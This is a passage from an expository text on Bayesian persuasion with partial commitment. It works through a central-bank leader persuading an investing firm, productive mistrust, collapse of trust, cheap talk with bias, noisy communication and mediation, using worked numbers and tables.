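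Lipnowski and colleagues show that the sender also needs at most 2n − 1 messages when there are n states. In the central bank example, this limit and the limit of one message per action are both three, and the leader needs all three messages at some levels of credibility.

### The leader's payoff

The leader can always get 1 by conveying no information. To get more, she needs favourable messages that bring more than 1. Q(γ) exceeds 1 only when γ is at least 3/4, where it equals 2. That is the highest payoff available, so the cap does not lower it. She should aim for exactly 3/4, since a stronger belief would be harder to produce without bringing more investment.

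Let f be the probability of a favourable message, so that f = 1 − k. The firm's belief after such a message is 3/4, which means that a good economy accounts for 3f/4 of the total probability and a bad one for f/4. Two limits on f follow:

- The overall probability of a good economy is 1/2, so 3f/4 can be at most 1/2, and f at most 2/3.
- The economy is bad and the leader interferes with probability (1 − χ)/2. She sends a favourable message every time, so f/4 must be at least (1 − χ)/2, and f at least 2(1 − χ).

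The credibility constraint for good economies is weaker than the one for bad economies, so it can be ignored. The two limits are compatible only if 2(1 − χ) ≤ 2/3, which means χ ≥ 2/3. If χ is lower, the leader cannot obtain a large investment, and her best payoff is 1.

At 2/3 and above, her payoff depends on what she can still get from unfavourable messages. The firm makes a small investment only if it believes the economy is good with probability at least 1/4, which requires at least one good economy for every three bad ones. If f is 1/2, the probability that the message is unfavourable and the economy is good is 1/8, and the probability that the message is unfavourable and the economy is bad is 3/8. This ratio is just high enough for the firm to make a small investment after every unfavourable message. The leader's payoff is then 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2, the same as under full commitment.

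If f is greater than 1/2, too few good economies remain for this. The remaining good economies have probability 1/2 − 3f/4, and they can support small investments with four times that probability, 2 − 3f. The leader's payoff is 2f + (2 − 3f) = 2 − f, which falls as large investments become more frequent. Raising the probability of a large investment by 4 percentage points brings her 8 points of investment, but it uses 3 points of good economies that could have supported 12 points of small investments.

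She would therefore like f to be 1/2, but low credibility forces it higher. When χ is 3/4 or more, f can be 1/2. When χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, the lowest possible f is 2(1 − χ), and her payoff is 2 − 2(1 − χ), or 2χ. Her best payoff is thus:

- 1 if χ is below 2/3,
- 2χ if χ is from 2/3 to 3/4,
- 3/2 if χ is above 3/4.

In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), an expert advises a client who cannot judge which service he needs. Here too, for some prices and priors, the expert gets the full-commitment payoff at every credibility above a threshold. The threshold is higher when the client is initially less willing to choose the service the expert is promoting.

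### The official report in each range

When χ is above 3/4, the leader's payoff and the firm's information are the same as under full commitment, but the official report has to change with χ because the leader always sends "high" when she interferes. In 200 cases, 100 with a good economy and 100 with a bad one, the firm should hear "high" in 75 good cases and 25 bad ones. If χ is 0.8, the leader herself sends it in 20 good and 20 bad cases, so the official report must return "high" in 55 of its 80 good cases and 5 of its 80 bad ones. In general, it returns "high" with probability 1 − 1/(4χ) in a good economy and 1 − 3/(4χ) in a bad one.

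At χ = 3/4 the second of these probabilities reaches zero. The leader herself sends "high" in 25 bad cases, the most the full-commitment solution permits. If she sent it in more, the official report could not compensate, because the second probability cannot fall below zero.

When χ is just below 3/4, the official report needs a third message. Suppose χ is 0.7 and there are 100 good and 100 bad cases. The leader sends "high" in 30 good and 30 bad cases. The firm's belief after "high" stays at 3/4 only if the message covers 90 good cases in total, so the official report returns it in 60 of its 70 good cases. That leaves 10 good and 70 bad cases. If a single message covered all 80, the firm would believe the economy was good with probability 1/8 and would not invest.

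The leader does better by dividing these 80 cases between two messages. "Medium" covers the 10 good cases and 30 of the bad ones, so the firm believes the economy is good with probability 1/4 and makes a small investment. "Low" covers the other 40 bad cases and reveals that the economy is bad. The firm invests 2 in 120 cases, 1 in 40 and 0 in 40, for an average of 1.4, or 2χ.

Here the theorem's β, the average belief over "medium" and "low", is 1/8. In this range, β = (3χ − 2)/(4χ − 2). As χ falls from 3/4 to 2/3, β falls from 1/4 to 0, so the unfavourable news in the official report has to get worse on average.

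| Credibility | Official report in a good economy | Official report in a bad economy | Leader's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% high, 25% medium | 25% high, 75% medium | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 69% high, 31% medium | 6% high, 94% medium | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 67% high, 33% medium | 100% medium | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 86% high, 14% medium | 43% medium, 57% low | 1.4 |
| 2/3 | 100% high | 100% low | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | No information | No information | 1 |

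At χ = 2/3, the message "medium" disappears and the official report fully reveals the state. The article's discussion of the theorem puts this case at χ = 3/4. That appears to be a slip, because the introduction correctly puts it at 2/3, and at 3/4 the message that disappears is "low".

If a leader with a credibility of 2/3 instead kept the report that was best under full commitment, the firm's belief after "high" would be only 5/8. The firm would then make a small investment after either message, and the leader would get a payoff of 1, the same as if she had said nothing.

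When χ is below 2/3, even a fully truthful official report cannot bring a large investment. At χ = 0.6, the firm would see "high" in all 100 good cases and in the 40 bad cases where the leader interferes, so after "high" it would believe the case is good with probability 5/7, or about 0.71. It would make a small investment after "high" and none after "low", giving the leader an average payoff of 0.7. The leader would do better by staying silent, which brings a small investment every time.

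### Credibility that differs between states

The theorem needs only one change when the sender's ability to interfere depends on the state. In the credibility constraint, χ becomes χ(θ), the probability that the official report stands in state θ:

(1 − k)γ(θ) ≥ (1 − χ(θ))μ(θ) in every state θ.

The splitting constraint and the expression to maximise stay the same. Lipnowski and colleagues prove this version in their appendix.

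Unlike the prosecutor, who needs credibility only in innocent cases, the leader needs some in both states. To get the full-commitment payoff of 3/2, she needs credibility of at least 3/4 in bad economies and at least 1/4 in good ones. She needs it in good economies because her best policy reports "medium" in a quarter of them. She would never send "medium" herself when she could send "high", so the official report has to go out unchanged at least that often.

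Suppose that the leader can always interfere in a good economy. The firm then hears "high" in all 100 good cases, and it makes a large investment only if it hears "high" in at most 33 bad ones. With 33, it knows that the economy is bad in the other 67 cases and invests nothing. The leader's average payoff is then 4/3. A credibility of 2/3 in bad economies is enough to reach this payoff, and higher credibility there cannot raise it. The leader therefore does as well with a bank that resists interference in 2/3 of bad economies and never in good ones as with one that resists in 2/3 of all cases, although the average credibility is only half as high.

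### Infinitely many states or actions

In many applications the state or the action is a quantity, such as a growth rate or an amount to invest, and can take infinitely many values. Lipnowski and colleagues show that their characterisation still holds if the sets of states and actions are compact and metrizable, as any closed interval is, and if payoffs vary continuously with the state and the action.

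A single state may now have probability zero, so the credibility constraint has to hold for every set of states. The concavification and quasiconcavification must also be upper semicontinuous, a requirement Lipnowski and colleagues build into the definitions in their draft. An upper semicontinuous function may jump, but its value at the jump must be at least as high as the levels it approaches from either side.

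The public-persuasion setting of Lipnowski and colleagues uses this extension because the state there can be any number from 0 to 1. Each person becomes willing to act once the expected state reaches some threshold. When these thresholds have a single-peaked distribution, the best official report reveals the state exactly if it is below some cutoff and sends one favourable message for all states above the cutoff. An influencing sender always sends that favourable message.

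Weak credibility limits how high the cutoff can be. The population's expected state after the favourable message must be at least the cutoff. Otherwise, an influencing sender would prefer to report a state just below the cutoff. If all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely and credibility χ is the same in each, the cutoff can be at most 1/(1 + √(1 − χ)).

If χ is 3/4, this limit is 2/3. With the cutoff at 2/3, the official report sends the favourable message with an overall probability of 1/4, and the average state is then 5/6. The sender also interferes with probability 1/4, and the average state in those cases is 1/2. The population cannot tell official messages from the sender's, so it expects a state of 2/3, which equals the cutoff. With full credibility the limit would be 1, and the official report could reveal every state.

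## What sender and receiver gain or lose as credibility falls

A weaker central bank never raises the leader's best payoff, but it can make the firm better off. The theorem's formula gives only the leader's best payoff, so we have to calculate the firm's profit from what the firm learns at each level of credibility.

### The firm's profit in the central bank example

In the leader's best equilibrium, the firm profits only from the message "high". After "high", the firm believes the economy is good with probability 3/4 and expects to earn 1/2 from either a large or a small investment. After "medium", that probability is 1/4, and a small investment breaks even on average. After "low", the firm invests nothing. Its expected profit is therefore half the probability that it receives "high", whenever the leader gives it useful information.

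With full credibility, the report is "high" half the time and the firm expects to earn 1/4. It would earn the same by making a small investment without a report. The report increases average investment by half but is worth nothing to the firm, just as the prosecutor's investigation is worth nothing to the judge.

When χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, "high" arrives with probability 2(1 − χ). When χ is below 2/3, the firm learns nothing useful and makes a small investment every time. Its expected profit is thus:

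- 1/4 if χ is below 2/3,
- 1 − χ if χ is from 2/3 to 3/4,
- 1/4 if χ is above 3/4.

The firm does best at a credibility of exactly 2/3, where it earns 1/3 on average. In the earlier example of 100 good economies and 100 bad ones, a firm facing a fully credible leader makes a large investment in 75 good economies and 25 bad ones, for a total profit of 50, and breaks even on its small investments in the rest. At a credibility of 2/3, it makes a large investment in all 100 good economies and in the 33 bad ones where the leader interferes, for a total profit of 67. It stays out of the remaining bad economies.

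The firm gains when credibility falls to 2/3 because the leader switches from a vaguer official report to a truthful one. Her interference itself hurts the firm. If the official report were truthful at every level of credibility, the firm would earn 1/2 with full credibility and only 1/3 at 2/3. At 2/3, her interference adds 33 bad economies to those reported as "high", and the firm will make a large investment only if the official report adds none, so she has to announce a truthful report. With full credibility she prefers a vaguer report because it yields an average investment of 3/2, while a truthful one would yield 1.

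Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust. The firm does best when credibility is exactly 2/3. At that level, the belief after "high" is exactly 3/4, which leaves the firm indifferent, so the equilibrium depends on the firm choosing the large investment. If credibility is even slightly lower, the leader can no longer obtain a large investment, because the official report is already truthful and the leader cannot make "high" more convincing. The firm's profit then drops back to 1/4.

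The firm can also gain when credibility becomes more expensive. In the version of the model in which the leader pays for her institution's credibility, Shishkin sets her cost at λ/2 times the square of average credibility. For λ between 2 and 3, she buys an average credibility of 1/λ, and the firm's expected profit is 1/2 − 1/(2λ), which rises from 1/4 to 1/3 as λ increases. For λ between 3 and 6, she keeps buying an average credibility of 1/3, the least that can bring a large investment. Above 6 she buys none, and the firm's expected profit returns to 1/4.

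### Which senders reveal more when they are trusted less

The leader has more to reveal at low credibility because, at full credibility, she hides that some economies are bad. She sends the message "medium" for 25 good economies and 75 bad ones, and the firm would stay out of the bad ones if it could identify them.

The prosecutor has nothing of this kind to reveal, because the judge already learns the state from her unfavourable message, "innocent". He gets the same information at every credibility level down to 4/7 and learns nothing useful below it. Either way, he gets 70 of 100 verdicts right.

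Lipnowski and colleagues turn this contrast into a general condition. They call a distribution of posteriors "show-or-best" if each posterior either reveals the state or gives the sender her highest payoff from any belief over the states that the prior allows. A sender is a "two-faced SOB" if, for every prior that allows exactly two states, some show-or-best distribution is optimal for her under full commitment. The prosecutor meets this condition because her investigation either proves innocence or brings a conviction. The leader does not, because "medium" neither reveals the state nor brings a large investment.

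Their Proposition 1 concerns generic models, in which the receiver is never indifferent between two actions when he is certain of the state, or between three actions at any belief that allows only two states. Almost all payoffs satisfy these conditions. In a generic model, if the sender is not a two-faced SOB, then for some prior that rules out no state, there are two credibility levels such that the receiver is strictly better off at the lower one, whichever sender-optimal equilibrium is played at each level.

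The receiver's information never becomes more useful as credibility falls if the sender, like the prosecutor, can improve on silence only by inducing the belief that brings her best outcome. If she has enough credibility to induce that belief, she can also give the receiver the same information as under full commitment. If she has less, she can do no better than stay silent.

With several possible improvements, however, productive mistrust can occur even when the sender is a two-faced SOB. As Shishkin stresses, the condition in the proposition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the firm can also make a very large investment, which is worth 10 to the leader, and does so when it is at least 90 percent sure that the economy is good. This is worth so much to the leader that, if fully bound, she would always either reveal a bad economy or bring the firm's belief to 0.9, which makes her a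 two-faced SOB. But if good and bad economies are equally likely at the outset, she needs a credibility of at least 8/9 to do this. Below 8/9, she cannot induce the very large investment, and the outcome is the same as in the original example. The firm's profit is then 1/4 until credibility falls to 3/4, and it rises to 1/3 as credibility falls further to 2/3.

For two states and a particular prior, Shishkin shows that productive mistrust occurs exactly when the sender would still prefer to withhold some of the bad news at the lowest credibility that lets her do better than with cheap talk. For the leader, that credibility is 2/3, where the official report has to be truthful. She would rather leave the firm with a belief of 1/4 that the economy is good, which gives her a payoff of 1, than split that belief between certainty of a bad economy and a belief of 3/4, which gives her an average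 payoff of 2/3.

### Why the extra information is worth something

The two-state proof of Proposition 1 starts from the lowest credibility at which the sender still gets her full-commitment payoff. For the leader, that credibility is 3/4. The firm then sees "high" in 100 of the 200 cases and holds a belief of 3/4. In the other 100 it sees "medium" and holds a belief of 1/4.

Now let credibility fall to 0.7. The leader still wants "high" to induce a belief of 3/4, but the credibility constraint pushes the average belief after unfavourable messages down from 1/4 to 1/8. We can get from the old information to the new in two steps:

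1. Split the 100 cases at a belief of 1/4 into 20 at 3/4 and 80 at 1/8.
2. Split those 80 cases into 40 at 1/4 and 40 at 0.

The result is 120 cases of "high", 40 of "medium" and 40 of "low", which is the leader's best policy at 0.7. Each split only adds to the firm's information. The new signal structure is therefore more informative in Blackwell's sense, so every decision maker, whatever their payoffs, does at least as well with it as with the old one.

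More information does not always change a decision, so the proof also has to show that the receiver uses it. At the new lowest belief, the sender gets less than either of the receiver's old actions would give her. The receiver breaks ties in her favour, so he would still take one of those actions if it were among his best options at that belief. Neither can be, since he takes a different action. In the example, the firm used to make small investments in the 40 bad economies that it can now identify, losing 1/4 on each and 10 in total. Averaged over all 200 cases, avoiding this loss raises its expected profit from 0.25 to 0.30.

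The argument works only with two states, because it relies on beliefs lying along a line. To extend the result to more states, Shishkin starts with a prior that puts probability on only two of them, chosen so that the receiver gains from lower credibility. He then gives the other states a small probability, in a way that keeps the sender's best payoff from suddenly dropping. If that probability is small enough, the receiver still gains.

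With three or more states, the proposition shows that the receiver is better off, but not that his information is better for every decision maker. The effect can still be stronger with this many states. Lipnowski and colleagues note that for some payoffs, the receiver strictly prefers every sender-optimal equilibrium under cheap talk to every one under full commitment. Shishkin knows of no exact condition for productive mistrust with many states.

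The proposition guarantees the effect at some prior, but whether it occurs and how large it is depend on the prior. In the leader's case, it occurs only if the firm's prior belief in a good economy is between 1/4 and 3/4. If the prior is 0.3, the firm's profit doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 as credibility falls from about 0.96 to 0.93. If the prior is 0.7, lower credibility can raise its profit only from 0.45 to about 0.47. If the prior is below 1/4, the firm never gains from lower credibility. Even at a favourable prior, it gains only over a limited range of credibility. These results assume that the leader and the firm play the leader's favourite equilibrium. In a babbling equilibrium, the firm earns the same at every level of credibility.

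### A smaller set of outcomes for the sender

Lower credibility never makes new outcomes possible, because the sender can reproduce any equilibrium at credibility χ′ when credibility is a higher χ. She announces an official report that follows the old one with probability χ′/χ and otherwise follows her old influencing strategy. When she interferes, she behaves as before. The old official report then determines the message with probability χ × χ′/χ = χ′, so the receiver faces the same mixture of messages and has no reason to respond differently.

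A leader with a credibility of 0.8 can reproduce the firm's best case by announcing a report that is truthful with probability 5/6 and otherwise returns "high" regardless of the state. The report is then truthful in 2/3 of all cases, as it would be at a credibility of 2/3. She chooses a vaguer report instead, because it gives her an average investment of 3/2 rather than 4/3.

A fall in credibility therefore cannot raise the sender's best payoff. The receiver can still gain, because the fall may rule out the outcome that the sender preferred to the receiver's best one.

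### Sudden drops in the sender's payoff

When credibility falls below 2/3, the leader's best payoff drops at once from 4/3 to 1. The prosecutor's drops in the same way at her threshold of 4/7, from 60 convictions to none. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. Their Proposition 2 shows that, with finitely many states and actions, the following three statements are equivalent:

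- The sender's best payoff never drops suddenly as credibility falls, at any level of credibility and any prior that rules out no state.
- Commitment has no value: at every prior, the sender's best payoff is the same under cheap talk as under full commitment.
- There is no conflict: whatever the state, if the receiver learned it for certain, the sender would get the highest payoff she can get at any belief.

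Few persuasion problems have no conflict in this sense. The prosecutor's problem has one, because a judge who learned that the defendant was innocent would acquit. A single state with such a conflict is enough to produce a collapse somewhere.

Two parts of the proof are short. First, if there is no conflict, the sender always gets her highest payoff by telling the truth and is never tempted to lie, so commitment adds nothing. Second, if commitment adds nothing, her payoff is the same at a credibility of 0 and of 1. Since her payoff never falls as credibility rises, it must also be the same at every level in between, so it cannot drop.

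It remains to show that any conflict leads to a collapse. The proof uses a prior that gives every state positive probability and at which the sender's cheap-talk payoff is at its lowest. If there is conflict, some other beliefs would give her more. With finitely many actions, her payoff rises in steps, so these better beliefs are some distance from the prior, and she needs a minimum level of credibility to reach any of them. Just below this threshold, she gets only the lowest payoff. At the threshold, she gets strictly more from favourable messages, which have positive probability, and no less than the lowest payoff from unfavourable ones, so her average payoff jumps.

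In the central bank example, the leader's cheap-talk payoff is lowest when the firm's prior belief in a good economy is below 1/4, because the firm then invests nothing. Suppose the prior is 0.2, so that 20 of 100 economies are good, and credibility is 1/4. If the official report is truthful, the firm hears "high" in all 20 good economies and in the 60 bad ones where the leader interferes. Hearing "high" therefore raises its belief to 1/4, and it makes a small investment in 80 of the 100 cases. The leader's payoff is 0.8, as high as under full commitment. If credibility is slightly lower, the firm hears "high" in more than 60 bad economies, so its belief stays below 1/4, it never invests, and the leader's payoff is zero.

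The proposition does not establish a collapse at every prior. At a prior of 0.3, for example, the leader's best payoff is 1.1 under full commitment and stays there until credibility falls to about 0.96. It then declines smoothly to 1 at about 0.93, where she is indifferent between her best report and silence. At lower credibility she stays silent. Her payoff never drops suddenly, but the firm's profit drops from 0.10 to 0.05 when she stops reporting.

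The result also depends on payoffs rising in steps. Suppose the firm can invest any amount from 0 to 1 and invests an amount equal to its belief that the economy is good, while the leader's payoff is the square of that amount. If the prior is 1/2, her best official report is truthful. The firm then hears "high" with probability 1 − χ/2 and raises its belief to 1/(2 − χ), so her average payoff is 1/(4 − 2χ). This falls smoothly from 1/2 to 1/4 as χ goes from 1 to 0. At any other prior, her payoff changes just as smoothly for χ below 1. Her payoff never collapses, even though a firm that knew the economy was bad would invest nothing and full commitment doubles her payoff at a prior of 1/2.

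### Small doubts about a credible sender

Many applications of Bayesian persuasion assume full commitment where a realistic figure might be 99 percent. A one percent doubt can sometimes eliminate the sender's payoff, and in those cases the applications would be of little use. Suppose the firm invests only if it is certain that the economy is good, and the leader gets 1 if it invests and 0 if it does not. With full credibility, she announces a truthful report and her payoff equals the prior probability of a good economy. At any lower credibility her payoff is zero, because she would report a good economy whenever she could change the message, so no report could make the firm certain.

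Shishkin gives a less extreme example by adding one option to the central bank's problem. The firm can also make a very large investment, worth 10 to the leader, but only if it is certain the economy is good. If the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, full credibility gives the leader an average payoff of 5. If credibility is at least 3/4 but below 1, the most she can get is 3/2, as in the original example.

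Lipnowski and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender's best payoff approaches its full-commitment value as χ approaches 1, at every prior that rules out no state, if and only if she "receives the benefit of the doubt". This means that, for every state, she can get her highest payoff across all beliefs at some belief that gives that state positive probability. The prosecutor meets this condition because the judge convicts while still thinking that the defendant may be innocent. The leader who needs the firm to be certain does not, because her best outcome requires the firm to rule out a bad economy.

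The proof uses the cap in the payoff formula. A sender with credibility χ below 1 interferes in every state with positive probability, so the average belief after favourable messages, γ, must give every state positive probability. As χ approaches 1, any such γ becomes feasible. She makes unfavourable messages as frequent as the credibility constraint allows, so they then account for nearly all messages. Her payoff therefore approaches the concavification of the value function capped at her payoff from a favourable message. If she can get her highest payoff at some γ that gives every state positive probability, the cap never binds and she loses nothing in the limit. In the example of the certain firm, every such γ gives her a payoff of zero, so the cap is zero and limits her payoff from every message, however rarely she interferes.

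Such failures are rare because they require an exact coincidence in the receiver's payoffs. A firm that invests only when it is certain the economy is good must be indifferent between investing and not investing even then. If it strictly preferred to invest, it would also invest when very slightly unsure. Lipnowski and colleagues show that the sender receives the benefit of the doubt for almost every specification of payoffs.

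A sender who passes this test may still need very high credibility. Suppose the firm gains 0.01 by investing in a good economy and loses 1 by investing in a bad one. It then invests only if the odds of a good economy are at least 100 to 1. Starting from even odds, the leader gets her full-commitment payoff of about 0.5 if her credibility is at least 0.99, and nothing if it is lower. Her payoff is robust in the sense of Proposition 3 because it does not drop as soon as credibility falls below 1. But the proposition covers only the limit as doubt vanishes, and a doubt of two percent would leave her with nothing.

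It also applies only to the sender's best equilibrium. In the death-penalty example of Lipnowski and colleagues, the prosecutor receives the benefit of the doubt, because the judge will impose a life sentence without being certain of guilt. Her best equilibrium payoff therefore holds up under small doubts about her credibility, but her lowest still approaches 0.

Other kinds of doubt lead to different conditions. In the model of Arieli and Stewart, the sender can hide results but cannot forge them, and the receiver does not know how many experiments she was able to run. Suppose her preferences do not depend on the state, and there is a small chance that she could not run any experiments. She then sometimes has nothing to show in every state, so silence cannot rule out any state. Silence must also lead the receiver to take the action that is worst for her, because otherwise she would hide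 results to avoid that action. She can therefore reproduce the full-commitment outcome exactly only if the belief that leads the receiver to take that action leaves every state possible. The leader meets this condition, because "medium" leaves the firm with a belief of 1/4. The prosecutor does not, because under full commitment the judge acquits only when certain that the defendant is innocent.

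## Senders whose preferences depend on the state

Many senders want different actions in different states, unlike the prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, and the leader, who always wants more investment. A manager who asks head office for a budget may want more money than her project needs, but she still wants a bigger budget for a bigger project. Since she partly shares head office's aims, she may reveal some information even when she can't commit to what she will report.

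Capping and concavifying no longer works when the sender's preferences depend on the state. The method requires the same messages to be favourable in every state, but for this sender a message can be the best choice in one state and the worst in another. She need not be indifferent among the messages she sends, and each state has its own incentive constraint. A graph of her average payoff at each belief does not show whether these constraints hold. Concavification still gives the best payoff of a fully bound sender, who faces no such constraints. But cheap-talk games can be hard to solve, as Kamenica and Lin note, outside special cases such as state-independent preferences and the uniform-quadratic example below.

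In Min's model, the rules of the earlier game still apply, including the credibility χ, but the sender's payoff can depend on the state. An influencing sender therefore chooses the message that is best for her in the state she has observed.

### A pigeon that may not arrive

With such preferences, an official report can help both players even if it contains no information. The idea goes back to a 1991 example by Roger Myerson, in which a sender communicates by carrier pigeon. The blog post *example where imperfect message* (2007) gives a version with two equally likely states and three actions:

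| State | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sender 2, receiver 3 | Sender 0, receiver 2 | Sender −1, receiver 0 |
| B | Sender 1, receiver 0 | Sender 2, receiver 2 | Sender 0, receiver 3 |

If the sender revealed the state, the receiver would choose X in state A and Z in state B. But in state B the sender prefers X to Z, so she would claim that the state was A. With reliable messages, the receiver therefore learns nothing useful and chooses Y. The sender's expected payoff is 1 and the receiver's is 2.

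Now suppose the pigeon gets through only half the time, and the sender releases it only in state A. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If it does not, the probability of state A is 1/3, because no pigeon arrives in half of the A cases and all of the B cases. At that belief the receiver is indifferent between Y and Z, so he can choose Y. The sender has no reason to release the pigeon in state B, where she prefers Y to X. Her expected payoff rises to 1.5 and the receiver's to 2.25.

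The same outcome is possible under partial commitment with a credibility of 1/2. The sender announces an official report that is always blank. When she can interfere, she sends a message in state A and leaves the report blank in state B. Because the official report is always blank, a blank report is weaker evidence of state B, so she is willing to send one in that state. Her payoff is 1.5, the most she could get with full commitment.

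### Why more credibility cannot hurt the sender

Min shows that the sender's best payoff never falls as χ rises. This is because, as with state-independent preferences, a more credible sender can copy any equilibrium available to a less credible one. Her official report can partly follow the less credible sender's influencing strategy, even if that strategy varies with the state.

In the pigeon example, a sender with a credibility of 0.8 can announce a report that with probability 5/8 is blank regardless of the state, and with probability 3/8 is blank only in state B. Blanks that don't depend on the state then occur with probability 0.8 × 5/8 = 1/2, as before.

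### A sender who wants a little more

The standard example comes from Crawford and Sobel. The state θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses a number a and loses (a − θ)², so he wants a to match the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants a to be higher than the state by a fixed amount b, called her bias.

After any message, the receiver chooses the action a equal to the average state given that message, so his expected loss is the remaining variance of the state θ. The sender's loss expands to (θ − a)² + 2b(θ − a) + b². The middle term averages zero because a is the average state, so her expected loss is the same variance plus b².

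Both players therefore prefer more information, and no choice of messages can reduce the b² part of the sender's loss. If she can commit fully, she reveals the state exactly, as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009). The receiver then loses nothing and the sender loses b².

Without commitment, she would not stick to this report, because if the receiver believed her, she would overstate the state by b. She can still send cruder messages if b is small. With two messages, "low" and "high", the sender at the boundary between them must be indifferent, so the action she wants must lie halfway between the two the receiver would take. If the boundary is at t, the receiver chooses t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". So t + b = (2t + 1)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

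At b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. The sender is indifferent only when the state is 0.3. She strictly prefers to send "low" in lower states and "high" in higher states.

At b = 1/4, the boundary falls to zero and cheap talk conveys no information. The receiver always chooses 1/2 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. The sender loses 1/12 + 1/16, or about 0.146. With full commitment, the receiver would lose 0 and the sender 0.0625.

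### How noise makes the sender more informative

In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) add errors to this example. With a fixed probability, the receiver sees a random message instead of the one the sender chose, and cannot tell that this has happened. In their main construction, the sender uses nearly all the available messages for the lowest states and one distinct message for each higher group of states. An error then almost always looks like a message sent in the lowest states. The effect is the same as if messages sometimes got lost and the sender stayed silent in the lowest states.

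Suppose b is 1/4 and the sender tries to stay silent in states below 1/6 and send "high" in the rest. If messages always arrive, this fails:

1. The receiver chooses 1/12 after silence and 7/12 after "high".
2. When the state is 1/6, the sender wants an action of 5/12. This is closer to 7/12 than to 1/12, so she sends "high".
3. The same is true in every state above 1/12, so the boundary falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Silence now points to even lower states, and the receiver responds to it with an even lower action.
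4. The boundary halves again, and it keeps halving until no state is left in which she would stay silent.

Now suppose that one message in ten gets lost. The sender is silent with probability 1/6, and the probability that she sends "high" and the message gets lost is 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12. A third of silences are therefore lost messages from high states. The receiver's best action after silence rises from 1/12 to 1/4, while his best action after "high" stays at 7/12 because errors never produce that message. The midpoint of the two actions is now 5/12, which is what the sender wants when the state is 1/6. She is willing to stay silent in every lower state, so the boundary stays at 1/6.

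The receiver's loss falls from 1/12 to 1/16, and the sender's falls by the same amount, from about 0.146 to 0.125. Some messages go missing, but without that risk no message would have been informative.

When b is small enough for cheap talk to work, noise also destroys information that would have arrived without it. Blume and colleagues separate the effects in an example with b = 0.1 and an error probability of 1/126. The noise lets the sender distinguish three groups of states instead of two, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. If the receiver got this finer information without errors, his loss would fall from 0.0308 to 0.0280. Losing the occasional message raises it to 0.0285. He also cannot tell which messages are errors, so he chooses a compromise action, which raises his loss to 0.0300, less than 3 percent below his loss without noise.

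Blume and colleagues prove that a small amount of noise can help both players at almost every bias b below 1/2. The exceptions are isolated values, such as 1/8 and 1/18, where noise cannot improve on the best cheap-talk equilibrium. For b between 1/4 and 1/2, any amount of noise short of certain error makes it possible to do better than with no communication. These results concern good equilibria, and babbling remains an equilibrium at every noise level. The results also rely on quadratic losses, which make the players agree about the value of information. With more general preferences, Blume and colleagues find that noise can still make communication possible and benefit the receiver, but it may not benefit the sender.

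### An official report of pure noise, or of truth

Under partial commitment, the sender can create this noise herself. At b = 1/4 and χ = 0.1, she can announce an official report that is always blank. When she interferes, she sends "high" in states above 1/6 and leaves the report blank in the others. The receiver then faces the same odds as with the lost messages. If χ is higher, she can make the official report blank less often and have it follow her own strategy the rest of the time. At b = 0.1, the best noise level is 1/126, so a credibility of less than 1 percent is enough to create it.

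Min uses two contrasting kinds of official report to improve on cheap talk, and the second kind is truthful. Suppose b is 1/4 and χ is 1/2, and the official report is "low" for states below about 0.39 and "high" for the rest. In the sender-receiver equilibrium with these two messages, an influencing sender sends "low" only in states below about 0.14. The receiver chooses about 0.16 after "low" and 0.62 after "high". He would like the boundary to be halfway between these actions, at 0.39, where the official report puts it. The sender wants an action 0.25 higher than he does in every state, so she puts her own boundary 0.25 lower.

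The truthful report informs the receiver directly, and it also makes the sender more candid when she interferes. Official "low" messages cover states up to 0.39, so the receiver does not respond to "low" with an extremely low action. The sender is therefore willing to send "low" in the lowest states, which she would never do under cheap talk. The receiver's loss falls to about 0.042, half its level without communication.

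Even a small chance of interference rules out full revelation. If the receiver matched the state after every message, a sender who interferes would choose the message for a state b above the true one. But as χ approaches 1, the official report can sort states into ever finer intervals, and her rare interference changes the meaning of each message less and less. Both losses then approach their full-commitment values.

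Min proves that, at every level of bias, both players can do strictly better under partial commitment than under cheap talk, and better still under full commitment. Unlike the firm in the central bank example, the receiver in the uniform-quadratic example cannot gain when the sender loses credibility, as long as the players reach the sender's favourite equilibrium. This is because his loss is always hers minus b².

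### What a neutral mediator could do

Goltsman and colleagues ask how much a neutral third party could improve communication in the same example. The sender reports privately to a mediator, who recommends an action to the receiver according to a fixed rule, which may be random. The receiver can ignore the recommendation. They prove that no mediator can reduce the receiver's expected loss below b(1 − b)/3 when b is at most 1/2. When b is above 1/2, no mediator can improve on babbling.

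The best mediator has to add noise whenever b is below 1/2, except at the isolated values where cheap talk is already as good. A mediator who only passed on or withheld information would not help, because the sender could withhold it herself. At b = 1/4, the bound is 1/16, which is exactly the loss when one message in ten is lost. In general, Blume and colleagues reach the bound by choosing the right amount of noise.

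The proof of the bound shows that a mediation rule is optimal if and only if the sender is certain to get her ideal action, b, when the state is 0. The lost-message equilibrium meets this condition, since a sender in state 0 stays silent and the receiver then chooses 1/4. Direct conversation over several rounds can also reach the bound, but with a finite number of rounds only if b is at most 1/8.

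A partly credible sender can do better than any mediator because her official report depends on the true state. A mediator knows only what the sender chooses to tell him. The truthful report at χ = 1/2 shows the difference for b = 1/4:

| Arrangement | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| Blank official report, χ = 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Best mediator | 0.063 | 0.125 |
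| Truthful two-message report, χ = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Full commitment | 0 | 0.063 |

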